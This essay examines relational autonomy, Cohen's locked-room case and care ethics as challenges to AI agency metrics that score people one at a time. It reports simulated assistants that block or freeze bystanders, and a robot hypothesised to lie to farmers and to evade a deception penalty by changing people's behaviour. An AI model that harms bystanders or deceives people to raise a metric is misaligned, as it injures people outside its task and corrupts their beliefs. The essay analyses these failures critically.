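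In 1989 the legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky made the causal claim that relationships with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones, rather than isolation, enable people to be autonomous. Her claim suggests looking at the Deferential Wife's history, and at whether anybody ever took an interest in what she thought, though it doesn't by itself settle whether she is autonomous.

A person-by-person metric can accommodate Nedelsky's claim without changing its structure. If a girl's teacher helps her become someone who can pursue a career, a good enough world model will predict higher scores for her later in life. But discounting reduces how much those later benefits count now. With one step per year and a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that is certain to be met in ten years has a capability of 0.35 and adds only 0.12 to the sum used to calculate her individual power now, whereas a goal already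 met would add 1. A designer who wants to give proper weight to relationships whose benefits take years has to choose a discount factor very close to 1.

Diana Meyers treats autonomy as a competency that good relationships produce. It is a set of skills for discovering what one is like, deciding what to be, and acting on that decision. A person's authentic self is whatever emerges as she exercises these skills, so it can keep changing. Upbringing can strengthen some skills and stunt others. According to Meyers, Western girls often learn an emotional receptiveness that helps them discover what they feel but get less practice defining and directing their lives, while boys tend to have the opposite problem.

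Meyers also distinguishes autonomy in particular situations from programmatic autonomy, her term for the capacity to decide large questions such as whether to have children or a career. The Deferential Wife may think for herself when handling a dinner party but never have asked herself whether she wanted to be this kind of wife. Individual power does not measure this difference. The robot supplies the list of possible goals, and the woman gets full credit for each goal she could attain, including those she lacks the skill to imagine for herself. Teaching her to imagine them would change her score only if it also changed how well she would pursue them.

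Friedman's view is the closest to Frankfurt's. In her view, a choice is autonomous if it accords with wants that the person has reflected on and endorsed. This reflection may involve feeling as well as reasoning, and it need not be conscious. She applies this to a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. Coercion makes the woman's choice less likely to reflect what she "really cares about", but the choice still can. The woman may even see that staying will reduce her future autonomy and decide that her marriage matters more. Friedman counts such a choice as autonomous if it passes a threshold, but less autonomous than the choice of a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

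On this account, the Deferential Wife could be autonomous, depending on what has gone on in her mind. Her individual power would be the same whether she had thought about her marriage for years or never at all. A robot that maximised this power would also have reason to keep her from closing off her own future options, although Friedman thinks a person can do so autonomously.

John Christman, another procedural theorist, asks whether a person would feel alienated from a desire, by judging it badly or recoiling from it, if she reflected on how she came to have it. Benson objects with the case of an 18-year-old student who does well, has many friends and spends a great deal of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on them. She may hold this idea so deeply that she would find nothing wrong with how she came to have it. The same could be true of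 the Deferential Wife, and this is the main reason some philosophers stopped looking for autonomy only inside the person.

### Relations as part of autonomy

Marina Oshana holds that an autonomous person must actually have power and authority over the matters that shape her life. The Deferential Wife lacks autonomy, she writes, "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient." Oshana also describes a woman under the Taliban who has no legal custody of her children, cannot support herself and may travel only with a male relative's permission. Even if this woman sincerely approves of these arrangements, she lacks autonomy on Oshana's view because she can carry out her plans only as long as someone else allows it.

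Conversely, a prisoner who has just been freed is autonomous, provided he is mentally competent, even if he would rather go back. Oshana is therefore not judging the content of anyone's wishes. Khader reports another of Oshana's examples, in which two women come to endorse life as submissive housewives by the same mental process, but only one lives in a society that offers a way out. On Oshana's account, the woman with a way out can be more autonomous.

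An agency metric distinguishes this pair quite well. If one housewife can leave for any of the same four lives as before and the other cannot leave, the first scores 2 bits and the second scores zero. So existing metrics come closest to tracking the account that gives social conditions the largest role, because, like that account, they depend on what a person could do and give little weight to what she thinks about it.

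Such metrics fail when a woman has options only by permission. If her husband always consents, she scores 2 bits, the same as a woman who needs nobody's consent. If he refuses one request in ten, her individual power is still 1.78 bits. Oshana would say he remains in charge in both cases. A designer could try to capture his control by assuming he would refuse whenever he could, however kind he is, and her score would then fall to zero. But if the designer assumed this about everyone, her score would also exclude whatever she can do only with the help of a friend or a surgeon, and relational theorists insist that such dependence is compatible with autonomy. A metric that fits Oshana's view would have to distinguish depending on people from being under their control, and a probability of success doesn't contain that information.

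In *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009), Westlund argues that autonomy is relational because it depends on a disposition to hold oneself answerable to critical perspectives from outside. An autonomous person takes challenges to her commitments as addressed to her and responds to them, though she doesn't have to convince anybody. Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position, but only one is ready to hear criticism and reply to it. That woman is autonomous even if she never changes her mind, while the other lacks autonomy. The Deferential Wife would probably lack it too, because if asked why she lives as she does, she would fall back on her husband's reasons.

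No existing agency metric would detect the difference between the two fundamentalist women, because they have the same options and behave the same way until somebody questions them. Benson doubts that Westlund's test is as free of values as she believes, since holding oneself answerable already means applying some standard to oneself. The test may also be too easy to pass, because someone who has fully absorbed an oppressive ideal is often very good at defending it.

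Westlund calls her account constitutively relational because answering for oneself essentially involves a possible questioner. Khader classes it as internal to the person because no actual questioner has to exist. If Khader is right, two people with the same psychology cannot differ in autonomy on Westlund's account, and a good enough psychological test could in principle score each of them alone. Even Oshana's account gives a verdict about one person at a time. Both accounts therefore challenge what should count toward a person's score more than the practice of scoring people individually.

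### Mackenzie's three dimensions

Catriona Mackenzie argues that these philosophers disagree because they mean different things by autonomy. In her chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), she divides autonomy into three dimensions rather than looking for a single set of conditions. A person can have each dimension to a greater or lesser degree.

Self-determination is having the freedom and opportunities to make important choices and carry them out. It depends on conditions outside the person, such as political liberties, safety from violence and an adequate range of options. Self-governance is having the skills to make choices that fit one's identity and values. Mackenzie draws on Meyers for the skills and on Christman for the fit. Self-authorization is regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life. It requires being ready to answer for oneself, as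 in Westlund's account, and having self-respect and self-trust, which usually depend on whether other people treat one as someone whose views count.

Mackenzie thinks Oshana was right that social conditions matter but overstated her case by making them necessary for self-governance. People under severe oppression still make plans and hold commitments that are plainly their own. On the three-part view, such a person has little self-determination but may have a good deal of self-governance. The Deferential Wife, by contrast, may have every legal freedom but little sense that her own wishes carry any authority. The dimensions also affect each other. A woman whose colleagues and boss constantly belittle her may stop trusting her own judgement, and then make worse use of the options she has.

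Empowerment and individual power mostly measure the opportunity part of self-determination. Individual power also partly measures self-governance, because a person who often picks the wrong item from a menu scores lower. Neither measure includes self-authorization. A designer could add scores for the missing dimensions but would then have to decide how to combine them. Mackenzie would resist a single formula, since she thinks the importance of each dimension varies with the setting. When a patient decides about treatment, her understanding of it and her ability to answer for her choice may matter most. For citizenship, a society might demand extensive opportunities but require little competence.

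Mackenzie also says explicitly that relational autonomy is a theory about individuals. It includes what she calls normative individualism, the view that the rights, welfare and autonomy of individuals matter and limit what groups may claim. This is close to the ethical individualism that Robeyns defends. Mackenzie combines it with a social account of persons, on which people form their identities through language, culture and group membership. Friedman argues in the same volume that a relational account can also keep independence as a worthwhile goal. Neither of them gives a designer any reason to score communities instead of persons.

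### Christman's objection

Christman accepts that people's identities are thoroughly social, but he rejects constitutive accounts such as Oshana's, which make a person's autonomy depend on how others treat her or on what options she has. Such accounts require a standard for which treatment and options are good enough, and Oshana's standard draws on an ideal of equality. If a competent woman considers this ideal and prefers a traditional hierarchy, Oshana would have to classify her as lacking autonomy, whatever her reasons. Christman concludes that such accounts are perfectionist, meaning that they build a view of the good life into a concept that was supposed to leave people free to reach their own.

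Christman treats the conditions that worry Oshana as matters of justice, and argues that a legitimate democracy must guarantee everyone the basic rights and capabilities that support autonomy. He and Oshana could therefore back many of the same reforms, but they differ over a woman who doesn't want those reforms. Oshana would say she lacks autonomy, while Christman would say she may well have it and may still be suffering an injustice.

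Westlund wrote her account partly to escape this objection, and it mostly does, since being ready to answer for oneself is compatible with almost any way of life. But it leaves out the material conditions that made Oshana's account attractive. Oshana's best defence is the example of the released prisoner, whose wish to return doesn't count against his autonomy. The example shows that she doesn't require people to value equality, but it doesn't rebut Christman's claim that she requires them to live in conditions of equality and chooses those conditions for a moral reason.

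### Khader's objection

Khader, a feminist philosopher, thinks that constitutive accounts harm the people they are supposed to help. On these accounts, autonomy consists partly in having better social conditions than oppressed people actually have. Because feminists have conflicting intuitions about cases like the Deferential Wife, she proposes to judge a concept of autonomy by what would follow from using it. Feminists want the concept to describe a character worth having and to limit interference in people's lives, and she argues that constitutive accounts do both badly.

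To serve as a guide to character, the concept has to show people how to act, and a list of social conditions can't do that. The natural advice is to use the opportunities that make up autonomy. Oppressed people lack some of those opportunities, so for them the advice is either empty or amounts to acting as if they had them. Khader gives the example of Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair, dresses expensively and hides her irritation because colleagues would otherwise think her hostile or incompetent. If autonomy means having whatever brings success in her society, the advice is to keep conforming, which reinforces her subordination. If it means living as an equal, the advice is to ignore these expectations, which will damage her career.

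This half of the argument works only against someone who uses a constitutive account as personal advice. Oshana could reply that she is describing a condition that societies should secure, not telling Lydia what to do. Khader would answer that the concept is then no longer connected to character, and that the word "opportunity" already covers what is left.

Her argument about interference is harder to deflect. It runs roughly as follows:

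1. The usual reason for not forcing people to do things for their own good is respect for their autonomy.
2. On a constitutive account, oppressed people have less autonomy than others simply because they are oppressed.
3. They therefore have a weaker claim to be left alone than the people who dominate them.
4. If opportunities are part of autonomy, forcing new opportunities on someone can count as increasing her autonomy.
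5. Coercion can then appear to respect the very thing that should have ruled it out, and what the person loses drops out of view.

The losses can be serious. Khader cites Uma Narayan's work on a community of women who veil partly because their income comes from a shrine that depends on their reputation for purity. Closing the shrine might give women in general more options while leaving these women poorer. Oshana accepts part of the conclusion, since she thinks strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes necessary to protect a competent person's autonomy.

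Other defenders object to an earlier step in the argument. Natalie Stoljar says that women need the freedom to depart from oppressive norms, and that nobody has to make them use it. Khader replies that the freedom to ignore a norm may require coercion, because norms persist as long as most people comply. Clare Chambers, for example, has proposed banning breast implants so that no woman faces pressure to have them. Mackenzie says that when a society fails to recognise someone as in charge of her life, the remedy is to reform the society and support the person. Khader thinks that this needs the further premise that self-governance outweighs opportunity when the two conflict, and that anyone who adds this premise has conceded that autonomy is really self-governance.

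She recommends sharply distinguishing a person's social conditions from her capacity to deliberate. This is useful advice for agency metrics because it would let a designer keep measuring options one person at a time, provided that nobody took a low score as a reason to discount what the person says she wants. The same danger arises for AI systems that score relationships.

### Humphries's defence

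In *Defending Relational Autonomy*, Humphries (2025) replies to critics of Oshana and other constitutive theorists. He concedes to Christman that their accounts are perfectionist but considers the perfectionism too thin to worry about. He answers the objection that hardly anybody would count as fully autonomous by arguing that we do lack autonomy in surprising ways, and that this is "a problem for the world rather than the theory."

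He denies that constitutive accounts are paternalist, because paternalism requires relations of power that these accounts necessarily oppose. A defender of these accounts therefore has a reason to reject the third step of Khader's argument, that oppressed people have a weaker claim to be left alone. If autonomy consists partly in not being under someone else's control, then an official who takes over a woman's decisions makes her less autonomous, however little autonomy she had before, and her oppression doesn't justify doing so.

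The reply is strong against officials or relatives who want to run a particular woman's life. It is weaker against a general law such as Chambers's ban, which puts nobody under a particular person's control and may free many women from pressure. The defender still has to weigh what some women lose under such a law against what others gain, and Khader's point about overlooked losses still applies.

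In an earlier conference abstract, Humphries goes further and suggests that no one is autonomous while any member of their society remains in relations that deny autonomy, and that being autonomous includes taking part in collective decisions about the public good. If this is right, it poses a deeper problem for a person-by-person metric than Oshana's or Westlund's accounts do, because nobody could work out one person's score without first knowing everyone else's. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate power, when made strongly averse to inequality, also stays low while anyone is badly off, but the scores of the better-off people don't fall. Humphries's claim is hard to accept in full, though, because it leaves no way to say that the Deferential Wife's husband has more autonomy than she does.

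### How relational autonomy reached AI ethics

Relational ideas about persons entered AI ethics partly through Ubuntu, a body of thought from sub-Saharan Africa according to which people become persons through their relations with others. Sabelo Mhlambi uses Ubuntu in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) to argue that the harms caused by automated decision systems are in essence violations of relational personhood.

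Many sets of AI ethics principles include respect for autonomy. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023) argue that these principles take autonomy to be rational self-determination, an idea from Western philosophy. They think this misses many of the ways in which AI can violate people's autonomy, as well as harms that continue the effects of colonisation and fall mainly on people who are already marginalised. They propose to rebuild the principle from feminist theories of relational autonomy and from Ubuntu ethics. Tiribelli (2026), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, extends the criticism to the neglect of Indigenous ideas about personhood and identity.

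It is doubtful that much has changed as a result. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) finds that writers on AI ethics tend to invoke Ubuntu in support of shared values without reworking the frameworks they already use. It makes an exception for work on privacy and consent, where some writers use Ubuntu to challenge the ideas that privacy is a personal right to control one's data and that a single act of consent makes collecting the data legitimate. These ideas are too simple for genetic data, because a woman who sends her DNA to a company also reveals a good deal about her sister.

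Elsewhere, AI ethics has often taken up the causal version of relational autonomy. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, a review of how AI shapes decisions, describes relational autonomy as the view that relationships and institutions significantly influence a person's capacity to govern herself. *Fatal deception*, an article on chatbots and vulnerable users, warns that chatbots can weaken this capacity by drawing people away from family and friends. A metric applied to one person at a time could in principle detect this damage, because an isolated person will eventually be able to do less.

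Some African philosophy departs further from the metrics and from relational autonomy. In *A Relational Theory of Dignity and Human Rights*, Metz (2024) presents his theory as an alternative to accounts based on autonomy. He grounds human dignity in the capacity to take part in harmonious relationships and understands human rights violations as degrading that capacity. Someone who could attain any of a thousand goals on her own would have about 10 bits of individual power, but if a machine had left her unable to share a life with anyone, Metz could still argue that it had violated her rights.

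## Interdependence: when one person's options depend on others

A designer can reject every relational theory of autonomy and still run into trouble by scoring people separately. What one person can do often depends on what other people are doing, so nobody can calculate her score without assuming something about how they behave. This leads to an objection that needs no theory of autonomy at all:

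1. A score for one person's options rests on an assumption about what other people will do.
2. What they do is not fixed. Her relationships with them can change it, and so can an AI system that acts among them.
3. The assumption behind her score may therefore fail as soon as other people use the options that their own scores credit them with.
4. So a set of separate scores can include options that people could not all use, and any total based on those scores can be too high.

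The first premise applies to every metric described so far. Calculating empowerment, for instance, requires the probability of each later state given the person's action, which depends partly on other people's behaviour. The second premise is hard to deny. How much the other two steps matter depends on the case. They matter a great deal in a thought experiment that the philosopher G. A. Cohen published in 1983.

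### Cohen's locked room

Ten people sit in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them can pick up the key, open the door and leave, but the door lets only one person out before it shuts for good. Nobody tries to leave. As Andreas Schmidt (2020) explains in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, Cohen held that each of the ten is free to leave but that they are collectively unfree, because each person's freedom lasts only while the others don't use theirs. Cohen was answering defenders of capitalism, who often say that any worker can rise out of the working class. He replied that even if this is true of every worker, the class is still imprisoned, because its members can't all rise together.

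Suppose the ten people in the room each decide once, at the same moment, whether to try to leave, and nobody gets through if several try. Each person has two possible goals, to be outside and to be inside. If the other nine stay put, she can attain either, so her empowerment and her individual power are both 1 bit. On either measure, the ten people's scores add up to 10 bits. But the group has only 11 possible outcomes, since either nobody leaves or one of the ten does, and log₂ 11 is about 3.5 bits. If the door stayed open for everybody, there would be 1,024 possible outcomes, or 10 bits.

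Each of the ten scores correctly describes what one person could do while the rest stay where they are, but the total is wrong because these descriptions no longer all hold once two people act. Heitzig and Potham don't add up bits, but their aggregate power has the same problem here. With ξ = 1, it is about −2.3 for both the locked room and the open one, because the individual scores are the same in both rooms.

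The scores change if the robot expects the other nine people to act differently. The scores below assume ζ = 2 and no discount for delay.

| How often each of the others tries to leave | Her chance of getting out if she tries | Her individual power | Sum for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 bit | 10 bits |
| One time in ten | 0.39 | 0.20 bits | 2.0 bits |
| Half the time | 0.002 | almost 0 bits | almost 0 bits |

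In the open room, she would have 1 bit in every row. Individual power therefore differs between the two rooms only if the robot thinks that somebody might try to leave.

### Can a theory of individual freedom explain the room?

Schmidt wants to keep the view that a society's freedom is some combination of its members' freedom, mainly because freedom is valuable for what it does for individuals. He asks how anyone who holds this view can say that people in the open room have more freedom than people in the locked one, since nobody leaves either room.

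Ian Carter, a philosopher who measures a group's freedom by adding up its members' freedom, replies to Cohen that any true claim about collective unfreedom can be restated in terms of individuals. Carter counts the combinations of things a person could do together and weights them by their probability. A gunman who demands your money or your life leaves you able to keep either one, but not both. Similarly, a worker trying to rise must work harder and spend less than someone who only wants to stay rich, so she has fewer combinations open to her. She is also less likely to succeed. Carter can therefore say that workers are individually less free, without referring to their class.

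This is a good answer about workers, but Schmidt points out that it doesn't help with the room. If nobody is going to leave, nobody will find the exit closed, so weighting by probability changes nothing. An agency metric that relies on accurate predictions of behaviour has the same weakness, because it would use the top row of the table and give every prisoner her full bit.

A stricter rule would credit a person with an option only if everybody could use it at once. This rule is right about the locked room, but John Gray showed that it is wrong in almost every other case. A telephone network can't carry calls from all its subscribers at once, and nobody concludes that they are unfree to make calls. A designer who played it safe by assuming the worst about other people's demands would also have to deny that people have the option of using most roads and hospitals.

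Matthew Kramer replies that options differ in value. Leaving a room is worth less if it shuts nine people in for ever, so each prisoner's freedom is worth less in the locked room than in the open one. Heitzig and Potham's Neutrality axiom rules out this kind of weighting. Schmidt thinks the reply is incomplete anyway, and changes the story to show why. Nine of the prisoners are now justly convicted, and if anyone leaves, the convicts who remain will serve exactly the sentences they deserve. The tenth is innocent. She must wait two hours before she may go, and if anyone else leaves first, she will be locked up for life. She would do nothing wrong by leaving, so Kramer's measure does not discount her freedom, even though for those two hours all her future options depend on what the other nine do.

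Schmidt's own solution comes from the republican theory of freedom, whose best-known defender is Philip Pettit. On this theory, someone with the power to interfere in a person's choices reduces her freedom even if he never uses that power, unless she has some control over it. A friend has the power to turn up at your house, but you can refuse to let her in or ask her to go, and the police can act if she breaks in while you are away. The prisoners have almost no such control over one another's power. Once one has left, the others cannot reverse or penalise the act, and they can prevent it only by leaving first and shutting everyone else in. Telephone subscribers, by contrast, could block one another's calls only by acting together, so each has very little power over the rest.

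Existing metrics give a wife who always gets her husband's permission the same score as a woman who needs nobody's. Schmidt's account suggests that a metric could distinguish them by including how far each other person could cut her options and whether she could prevent, stop or penalise that. Such a metric would still score one person at a time, and it would lower the scores of all ten prisoners even if none of them ever moved. It would be hard to calculate and would require moral judgement. Schmidt considers a woman whose only way to stop a man from humiliating her is to shoot him, and sensibly denies that this gives her proper control.

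### Assistants that disempower bystanders

Prisoners in Cohen's room can take away each other's options without meaning harm, and an AI assistant can do the same to people it isn't serving. Yang and colleagues describe a program that manages one person's calendar and keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their work.

They call this effect bystander disempowerment. To measure it, they take the bystander's effective empowerment at each step, discount later steps and add up the results. They do this once for the trained assistant and once for a reference assistant, while the user and the bystander follow the same rules of behaviour both times:

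D = (bystander's total with the reference assistant) − (bystander's total with the trained assistant)

If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The measure can detect losses that a count of reachable states would miss. For example, if somebody else now decides when a door opens, the bystander may still get into the next room, but her own actions have less effect on whether she does.

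Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this happens. It concerns actions that increase the user's empowerment, now and later, and reduce the bystander's. The trained assistant may take such actions more often than the reference assistant does. If the bystander loses more from these extra actions than she gains from the assistant's other behaviour, she ends up with less empowerment. For example, if the assistant takes ten extra actions that each reduce her empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, and she gains at most 1.5 bits in other ways, she loses at least half a bit overall. The theorem is mostly arithmetic, since it assumes a limit on the gains and subtracts them from the losses. A narrow corridor harms nobody until someone blocks it, so the theorem is useful for directing attention to what the assistant chooses to do.

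The experiments measure how often assistants make such choices in one artificial world. Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts of walls and boxes on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four levels of capability. In each layout, a simulated user and a simulated bystander each walk to a goal square and then receive a new goal. The researchers trained two assistants for each layout, one to maximise the user's empowerment and the other to infer the user's goal and help with it. The percentages are the shares of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

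| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives was small enough to be chance for the two weaker assistants, but not for the two stronger ones. The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the stronger assistants' difference must come from what they learned to do. Greater capability did not always make things worse. Under the empowerment objective, the rate fell once the assistant could move any box, perhaps because it could then help the user without having to block anyone.

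The harm differed at each level. In a layout where the assistant could only push boxes, it pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the run. An assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap out of them and stood in it. One that could move any box left the bystander shut in the corner where the bystander had started, since the user had no reason to go there.

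An assistant trained to infer the user's goal froze the bystander so often that it disempowered them in 96% of layouts. In the layout that the researchers examined closely, it did this whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bystander's movements acted as noise that interfered with the user's progress towards the goal, and that freezing removed this noise. The assistant trained on empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander. The program that calculated the user's score assumed that the bystander moves at random, so the score already allowed for the bystander getting in the way.

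If this explanation is right, it supports the first premise of the argument about interdependence, because an assumption about other people affected how the assistant treated them. The assumption was also false, since the simulated bystander always took the shortest route to its goal. An assistant that expected this might have noticed that the bystander was about to enter the user's corridor and found freezing worthwhile after all. The same program also assumed that the assistant would move at random for the next three steps. It therefore treated an assistant standing guard in a doorway as likely to wander off, so the calculation may have understated what some bystanders lost.

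Whether a bystander counts as disempowered also depends on the reference the assistant is compared with. Yang and colleagues describe their reference as no assistance, but it is an assistant that acts at random, and a random assistant that can move any box will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident. Leaving the bystander in the corner therefore counts as disempowerment, but it wouldn't if the reference were an assistant that did nothing. By choosing a reference, a designer partly answers the moral question of whether an assistant owes help to people it isn't serving.

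### Adding the bystander's score

One possible remedy is to train the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further layouts in which people had to fetch a key to enter their goal. In 106 of these, an assistant trained on the user's empowerment alone had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all of them, the bystander reached goals more often and the user less often.

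The user's loss isn't necessarily a fault, since some of the user's earlier gain came at the bystander's expense. But the two scores had equal weight, and the experiment doesn't show that they should. A plain sum also doesn't protect whoever has less. If both start with 1 bit, and the user gains 1 bit while the bystander loses hers, the sum stays the same, but Heitzig and Potham's aggregate power would fall. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each one can do, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic.

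Small grids like these can show that an assistant with no hostile aim may take options away from bystanders, and that its objective affects how often it does so, but they can't show how often real assistants will. The program that generated the main layouts was designed to place the user where boxes could hem it in, so the user needed help more often than a typical person in an office does.

The simulated people also never learn. A hospital patient who keeps finding a nurse's robot in the corridor might ask someone to move it, which would reduce her loss, or she might give up walking. If she gives up walking, the definition of bystander disempowerment could miss the harm, because it assumes she behaves the same way with both assistants. Once she always stays in bed, her effective empowerment is zero with either one, so D is also zero. Yang and colleagues leave adaptive bystanders to future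 work, but this example suggests that researchers would have to record how people behaved before the assistant arrived.

However, Yang and colleagues found the harm by scoring the bystander separately. Their results are therefore a strong reason to measure people besides the one an assistant serves, but a weaker reason to stop scoring people one at a time.

### Averaging over other people's goals

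Heitzig and Potham score everybody. Their robot averages over every goal that each other person might have, as it did for Ben when Ana wanted the heavy gate open, rather than treating other people's movement as random.

This works well in Cohen's room. Each of the other nine prisoners has two possible goals, so the robot expects each to try the door half the time. Ana's chance of getting out is 1 in 512, and her individual power is almost zero. Aggregate power with ξ = 1 is about −3.3 for the locked room and −2.3 for the open one. The formula therefore ranks the open room higher even if nobody will ever leave, which Carter's measure could not do. The robot considers what the other prisoners might want and doesn't rely on their being content to stay.

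The averaging still allows people to respond to one another in some ways. People in Heitzig and Potham's model adapt to what the robot has already done, because its past actions have changed the state of the world. Other people's past actions can affect the calculation in the same way. If the prisoners agree to queue in a random order, and each may either leave or pass the key on, Ana's chance of getting out rises to about one in five. The robot can predict this increase once the agreement exists, so it has a reason to help the prisoners reach one.

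A smaller example shows what the averaging leaves out. Ana and Ben want to spend the evening together and only have to decide between a café and the park. Each has two possible goals, one for each place, and an evening apart satisfies neither. With ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and no discount for delay, the scores depend on how they decide.

| How they decide | Ana's power | Ben's power | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|---|
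| Each goes to the place he or she prefers and hopes to find the other | −1 bit | −1 bit | −2 |
| They always meet at the café | 0 bits | 0 bits | −1 |
| Ana always chooses and Ben follows | 1 bit | −1 bit | −1.32 |
| They toss a coin to decide who chooses | 0.17 bits | 0.17 bits | −0.83 |

No arrangement gives both of them 1 bit, because there is only one choice to make, and Ana can have full control over it only if Ben has none. But the aggregate still ranks the arrangements sensibly. Tossing a coin comes first, and Ana's permanent control comes below a fixed habit, so the robot would have some reason to encourage the couple to share the decision. In this case, separate scores that take the other person's behaviour into account do reflect the relationship between two people.

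Suppose that Ana and Ben nearly always want to go to the same place. Even if each just goes where he or she likes, they will meet nearly every evening, and both will get what they wanted. The robot would still give each of them −1 bit, the same score it would give each member of a couple who always wanted different places and so never met. This is because when it calculates Ana's chances of going to the park with Ben, it averages over Ben's wishes as if they were unrelated to hers.

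People who know each other well often have connected wishes. Ana and Ben may have similar tastes, or Ben may have come to like the park because Ana enjoys it. He may also want whatever Ana wants. The formula cannot directly represent this last wish, because what Ana wants is not part of the state of the world unless she has done something to reveal it. If she phones Ben to ask for the park, the call is part of the state, and a good model may predict that he will come. The averaging therefore does more damage among people who understand each other without asking than among people who tell each other what they want.

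A designer could let the robot learn which wishes tend to go together, but the robot would then need beliefs about people's actual goals, which Heitzig and Potham set out to avoid. Using game theory, the robot could instead assume that each person correctly predicts the others and responds as well as possible. Heitzig and Potham reject this too, because real people often mispredict each other. They leave open the question of how people influence one another's power, and recommend combining game theory with studies of how people behave to answer it.

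### False beliefs about other people

In Heitzig and Potham's example model of human behaviour, a person acts partly from habit and partly on what she believes others will do, and those beliefs may be mistaken. This is realistic, but it also means that the robot can change her beliefs to raise people's scores.

Heitzig and Potham predict that a robot designed to increase aggregate human power might mislead people about each other in dilemmas where people who understand each other correctly tend to settle into behaviour that leaves everyone with less power. Two farmers who share a pasture might be in this position. Each could do more in the long run if neither overgrazed it, but each is tempted to put out a few more cows. The robot falsely tells each farmer that the other will take revenge on anyone who overgrazes. Both believe it and hold back, so the pasture recovers and aggregate power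 rises. The farmers won't discover that the threat is false unless one of them tests it.

This is a hypothesis that Heitzig and Potham do not formally analyze, but it follows quite naturally from the formula, because individual power does not separately account for whether a person's beliefs are true. They also say it is unclear whether such manipulation is undesirable, since the robot would do it only when it increased human power by their measure. That seems too generous, because the two farmers now cooperate out of fear of each other, and the scores reflect this damage only if it later keeps one of them from achieving a goal.

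They propose subtracting a penalty from the robot's reward when people's beliefs about each other differ from the robot's own predictions. The penalty would use a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. If a farmer thinks his neighbour is 90% likely to take revenge and the robot's model puts the chance at 10%, the distance is about 2.5 bits. The penalty would discourage the robot from lying about other people and reward it for sharing its predictions.

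It would help, but the robot would still deceive people whenever the gain in power outweighed the penalty, so the designer would have to decide how much power to give up so that people have accurate beliefs about their neighbours. Because the standard for accuracy is the robot's own model, the robot would also have an incentive to spread that model's mistakes. It could also reduce the penalty without correcting the farmer's beliefs, by making the neighbour as vengeful as the farmer believes he is. Sharing accurate predictions can also harm the people they describe, since a husband who knows exactly how his wife would act under each goal she might have can more easily stop her.

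## Care: when helping one person limits another's options

A carer gives up some of her own options so that someone else can have more. If a daughter looks after her frail mother at home, she can't take a job in another city, but her mother can get up, eat properly and see her friends. When each woman's agency is scored separately, the daughter's score goes down and her mother's goes up. Neither score includes the value they may place on their relationship itself, apart from any options it gives them.

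A parent holding a toddler back from the road is less of a problem for Heitzig and Potham's robot, because the robot considers future choices. The toddler loses a few seconds of freedom and keeps a lifetime of later options. The carer's losses are harder to score.

### What care ethics claims

Care ethics is an approach to moral philosophy that begins with people who need help and the people who give it. Care ethicists criticize other moral theories for beginning with independent adults who deal with one another as equals. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, Eva Feder Kittay (2011) points out that nobody is independent for a whole lifetime, because people move in and out of dependence as they grow up, fall ill and grow old. Kittay's daughter Sesha, who was 40 when Kittay wrote the paper, can't speak or read, and can't walk without help. She loves music, bathing, good food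 and company.

Many disabled campaigners have asked for independence instead. Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, defined it as making one's own decisions, whoever does the physical work. Kittay thinks the campaigners achieved a great deal, but that their ideal leaves out people like Sesha, who find it difficult to make decisions, and draws attention away from the workers who do the washing and dressing. She adds that help counts as care only if the person can take it up.

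Individual power can reflect this last point. Suppose a woman who can't speak might want music, a bath, a meal or company. A carer who has known her for years can tell from her face which she wants, so the woman has 2 bits of individual power. With a new carer who guesses at random, she has −2 bits, like the person whose four doors open onto random rooms. Her abilities are the same with both carers, so the difference comes entirely from how well each understands her.

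According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, the political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into four phases: caring about a need, taking responsibility for it, giving the care and receiving it. She includes the last phase because a carer has to consider the other person's position as that person sees it. She also coined the term "privileged irresponsibility" for the way well-off people can buy care, leave the hands-on work to others and avoid responsibility for whether the care is adequate.

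Virginia Held (2004) argues in *Care and Justice in the Global Context* that relations with others partly constitute a person, the claim that causes the most difficulty for separate scores. She says a mother looking after her child is often pursuing "the mutual interest of both together" rather than her own interest or the child's. The mother values the child and their relation for their own sakes, not as a way to satisfy her preferences. Kittay similarly says that the harm care ethics tries to prevent is the severing of valued connections. Neither thinks care excuses everything. Held says that people who look after a frail old woman should respect her autonomy when possible, and that relations of care can become dominating or exploitative.

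### A daughter, her mother and a machine

A made-up example shows how aggregate power ranks different ways of providing care. A mother has four possible goals and can attain all of them with good care, but only one without it. Her daughter has nine possible goals. One is to look after her mother herself, and only one of the other eight is compatible with that. With ξ = 1 and no discount for delay, the scores are as follows.

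| Who provides the care | Daughter's power | Mother's power | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The daughter alone | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.42 |
| The daughter and a machine together | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| A machine alone | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1.42 |
| Nobody | 3 bits | 0 bits | −0.17 |

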